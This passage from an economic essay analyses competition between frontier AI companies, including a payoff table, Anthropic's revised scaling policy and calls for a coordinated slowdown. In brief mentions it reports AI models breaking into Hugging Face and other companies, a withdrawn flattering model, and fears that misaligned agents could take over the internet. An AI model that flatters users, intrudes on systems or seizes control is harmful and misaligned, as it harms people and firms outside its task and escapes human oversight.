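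Faster growth would still shorten the dangerous period in this example, so a failure to cooperate does not by itself make slowing down safer. Shulman's point about conquest is harder to reconcile with the model. If rich countries keep spending part of their new wealth on dangerous technology to stay ahead of one another, risk may not fall as they grow richer.

Trammell had recognised part of the problem when Aschenbrenner posted the draft in 2019, and suggested extending it to compare a world planner with countries that each set their own safety spending. The 2024 version answers the objection in general terms. It concedes that bad policy could weaken or reverse the result, and cites work by Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that actual policy is far from the best. But it maintains that slowing technology lowers the risk only if policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the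 benefits of growth.

A few competing companies make most of the AI decisions that these models assign to a planner. Jones writes that the laboratories create huge externalities and that the outcome is almost certainly inefficient without intervention. One remedy Jones raises is taxing AI chips to fund safety research. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) likewise finds that the danger depends on market structure and institutions as well as on the technology.

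## Competition between AI companies and the abandoned promise to pause

Companies that develop frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, have to consider what their rivals will do when deciding how quickly to move. Their customers want AI that does what they ask, but they also want the most capable model available. A company that spends longer on safety may lose customers to one that doesn't.

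### The case that competition makes AI behave

Robin Hanson, who proposed charging developers for near misses, expects law and competition to keep most AI systems in order. Marginal Revolution's *Robin Hanson on AI and existential risk* quotes his prediction that many organisations will supply many AIs, with several similarly able competitors in each area. To win customers, he argues, suppliers will have to make their AIs behave in "civil, lawful ways". Makers and customers will in effect choose an AI's values, which they will see in its everyday behaviour and can test in unusual situations. He expects them to bear most of the losses from any mistake, which gives both a reason to keep checking. He grants that competition sometimes leads firms to cheat customers in ways they can't see, or to pollute, but considers such cases rare.

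OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering version of GPT-4o fits this account, but the break-ins of 2026 do not, because they harmed companies that had neither made nor bought the models.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes another way a market could reward safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recalls asking recruits who had chosen Anthropic for one of its practices to give that reason to the companies they had turned down. After a few did, he writes, the other companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. Amodei calls this effect the "Race to the Top" and compares it to Adam Smith's invisible hand. Good AI researchers are scarce, so a company that neglects safety may find it harder to hire them, a market pressure much like those Simon described.

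*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI, offers some outside support for this. It reports that Anthropic published the first corporate framework for managing catastrophic AI risk in 2023 and that 11 other companies later adopted similar ones. But publishing a framework costs a company far less than holding back a product.

### Why companies that fear the result might race anyway

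The economist James Miller, who wrote a free-market textbook, thinks markets are probably leading towards a superintelligence that kills everyone. His essay *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* starts with a noisy bakery, whose neighbours can bargain with it, and then makes the externality harder to deal with at each step. If the bakery's smoke covers a whole city, there are too many victims for bargaining, but a government can measure the pollution and limit it. Smoke that harms the whole world requires governments to cooperate, which they do badly. If the harm comes years later, politicians gain little by acting now. Finally, people may disagree about whether the smoke is harmful.

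Miller argues that an AI catastrophe has all the features that make the bakery's smoke hard to control. It would be global and delayed, and people dispute how likely it is, while the profits from AI are immediate and could reach trillions of dollars. A company that slows down expects a rival to overtake it, and an employee who refuses to work on more capable models expects someone else to take the job. Competition could therefore keep everyone working towards a superintelligence even if they all believed it threatened humanity and were willing to give up much of their wealth to reduce the risk.

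A reader of the essay objected that this describes employees better than chief executives. A chief executive who wants to survive can redirect a whole company's resources. Whether that would help depends on how much one company's restraint reduces the danger.

### A payoff table for two companies

Suppose two equally good AI companies, A and B, compete for $100 billion of profit. Each can race or pause for safety work. If they make the same choice, they split the profit equally. If only one pauses, it gets $20 billion and the other gets $80 billion. The chance of a catastrophe that wipes out both is 5% if both pause and 20% if either races. These numbers are invented. Multiplying each company's profit by the chance of avoiding catastrophe gives its expected profit, in billions of dollars:

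| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A 47.5, B 47.5 | A 16, B 64 |
| A races | A 64, B 16 | A 40, B 40 |

If B pauses, A expects $64 billion from racing and $47.5 billion from pausing. If B races, A expects $40 billion from racing and $16 billion from pausing. The same is true for B, so each does better by racing whatever the other does. Both therefore race and expect $40 billion each, although they would have expected $47.5 billion each if both had paused. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the AI companies.

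The calculation so far counts only the profits that the companies would lose in a catastrophe, but the people who run them presumably also want to live. Let L be the extra loss, in billions of dollars, that they would attach to a catastrophe. If both companies pause, each expects 47.5 − 0.05L, while a company that races alone expects 64 − 0.2L. When L is above 110, a company does better to pause if its rival pauses. But if its rival races, the risk is 20% whether or not the company joins in, so pausing only loses it money, however much its directors fear death. This is Miller's case, in which both companies would like to pause together but neither will pause alone.

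Other assumptions give other results:

| Assumption | Best choice if the rival pauses | Best choice if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Companies care only about profit | Race | Race |
| They count a catastrophe as an extra loss of more than $110 billion | Pause | Race |
| They count it as an extra loss of more than $460 billion, and a pause by one company cuts the risk to 15% | Pause | Pause |
| They care only about profit, but customers prefer caution, so a company that pauses alone gets $55 billion and its rival $45 billion | Pause | Pause |

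If companies care only about profit and customers don't reward caution, someone has to enforce a pause, because each company would gain by breaking an agreement that its rivals kept. If companies fear a catastrophe but none can reduce the risk alone, it may be enough for each to check that its rivals have stopped. Miller's reader is right if one company's pause makes a real difference to the risk, and Hanson is right if customers move to the more careful company. A company with a long lead could also pause for a while without losing customers.

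### Anthropic's promise before and after February 2026

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy set out levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each level would require. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as writing that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

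The promise always had an exception. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund report that the second version, from 2024, broadened the exception. If a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, and would then urge the US government to regulate. This exception was in a footnote, and many people thought the promise was binding.

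Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. It separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company kept its existing safeguards, including filters that block help with making chemical and biological weapons, but it changed stronger protection against governments stealing its models from a commitment to a recommendation.

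Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. For now, the term means models that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs.

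Anthropic's main reason was that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company could lose its ability to do safety research. In the payoff example, one company's pause would raise the risk above 20%. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation had not yet arisen. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

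Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons for the change. It had struggled to tell whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and by the time these finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic also said that governments had acted slowly and that no company could meet the strictest security standard alone. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force it to pause. Heavy damages for near misses could discourage honesty in the same way.

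Many outside observers believe that Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and some conclude that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. Williams and Freund also reacted badly at first, because a pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have prompted governments to act. They became more positive because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and because the new policy requires it to publish safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. But they worry that other companies will weaken their promises without disclosing more, and they note that Anthropic still largely judges its own progress.

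Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards, which it could relax if its rivals were careless. It now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if its rivals are careful or it has a clear lead. When companies fear a catastrophe but none can reduce the risk alone, they may end up all pausing or all racing, and the starting point can decide which. If two companies each wait for strong evidence that the other is being cautious, both will race.

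### Calls for a slowdown

By June 2026 Anthropic was calling for a globally coordinated pause or slowdown, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). In July, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI companies could be close to automating their own research, and that each company and country faced "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By the next day the letter had more than 1,200 signatories, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

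The letter supports Miller's description of the race, but it also shows that employees have an alternative to resigning one at a time. Chief executives also seem to have some freedom to pause alone, at least briefly, after a serious enough incident. Axios reports that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face that month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its own training.

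On 12 September Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He believed an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. The Hugging Face incident especially worried him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable group of AI agents could take over the entire internet.

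Amodei proposed that each company first admit outside evaluators with access much like an employee's. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support. Miller had suggested letting AI companies collude because collusion slows innovation, which is normally harmful but would be an advantage in AI. One of his readers replied that each company would have a large incentive to break the agreement. Evaluators inside each company could make cheating easier to detect.

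*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly supported Amodei's essay within nine hours. Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after the essay.

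Amodei outlined a possible law in his second essay, on 30 November. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and let the government block dangerous training or releases. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build later ones. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better versions of themselves.

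For now, Anthropic will wait 14 days, not the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter period to pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors and keep up in the race. If a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival, waiting 14 days uses up about a sixth of its lead, while waiting 60 to 90 days uses up two-thirds or all of it. The difference between the two periods gives a rough idea of how much competition limits Anthropic's caution. Investors did not obviously object to the announcement, since Anthropic's shares were up about 8% that morning, but share prices move for many reasons.

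Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" in a race where American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project disagrees, estimating in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the delay postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days because research continues in the meantime. A 14-day wait after every new model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a 60-to-90-day wait would delay it by about two months. These are median results from a model with very uncertain assumptions.

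Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, try to negotiate a slowdown with China, and resume as slowly as possible if that failed. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, and argues that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. So countries face much the same problem as companies. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

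### The charge of regulatory capture

Some critics suspect that the companies want rules for their own benefit. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. His reason, quoted by VandeHei and Allen, is that the requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". If testing and evaluators cost $20 million a year, a company with annual revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it on them, while a company with revenue of $20 million would spend all of it.

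In September, Sacks had dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Anthropic's short delays only partly meet that challenge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that a race for customers and investment makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself.

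Sacks's argument about fixed costs is strong against rules that cover every small business with a customised model. It is weaker against rules for frontier developers, which Amodei proposes. But exempting everyone else would leave a gap, because safety advocates also worry about smaller models that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

A rule can be useful even if it serves a company's interests. The Montreal Protocol suited some American chemical manufacturers and still protected the ozone layer. A slowdown that let the leading AI companies keep their lead might also suit them, which is a reason to have someone else write the rules.

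### When innovation makes the danger cheaper

Innovation relieved metal scarcity by making more metal available, whereas innovation in AI makes the technology that might cause harm cheaper. As Toner argues, an ability costs much less to reproduce once someone has achieved it.

Suppose the computing cost of using a given AI ability fell 13-fold a year. The $1,000 of computing that each successful attack on Firefox required would then fall to about $77 after one year and $6 after two. In Simon's loop, the price rises as the problem worsens, but here it would fall as more people became able to do harm.

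Defence becomes cheaper too. At the same rate, a search for software flaws that cost $100 million in 2026 would cost $7.7 million a year later, and developers could test their own models far more thoroughly for the same money. But much of the cost of defence is for things other than computing, such as the staff a hospital still needs to install an update and check that its equipment works afterwards.

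Lower prices also encourage people to use AI more. If a 13-fold fall in price led to 13 times as much use, each use would have to become 13 times safer to keep the number of accidents the same. Competition lowers prices automatically, but it improves safety only where someone has a reason to pay for it.

### What a pause would cost

Restraint also has drawbacks. Some opponents of a pause argue that AI able to replace human labour would raise economic growth about tenfold and eventually drive nearly all innovation, so pausing it would come to mean halting most growth. They compare this to pausing electricity in 1880, when it was one technology among many but most later progress would depend on it. Amodei also gives a personal reason for not stopping, which is that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later.

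Suppose, as in Charles Jones's example, that advanced AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. If a one-year pause delays the faster growth by a year, people will afterwards consume about 7% less each year than they would have without the pause. Jones values a year of life at six times a year's consumption, so a 7% loss of consumption is about as bad as a 1.2% chance of extinction. On these rough assumptions, the pause is worthwhile if it reduces the total risk of extinction by more than 1.2 percentage points. The threshold would be higher if the delay also held up treatments that save lives.

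The comparison with electricity exaggerates the economic loss from a pause that stops only the training of more capable models. Businesses could still find new uses for the models they already have, as factories found new uses for electricity for decades after the first power stations opened. However, a pause enforced by limiting the supply of AI chips would also slow robotics and other uses of existing models.

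If the growth argument is right, a pause will become more expensive as the economy depends more on AI. A pause in 2026 would mostly postpone future gains, whereas a later one could interrupt work that people already relied on. Governments that wait for clearer evidence of danger may therefore find it harder to act once they have it.
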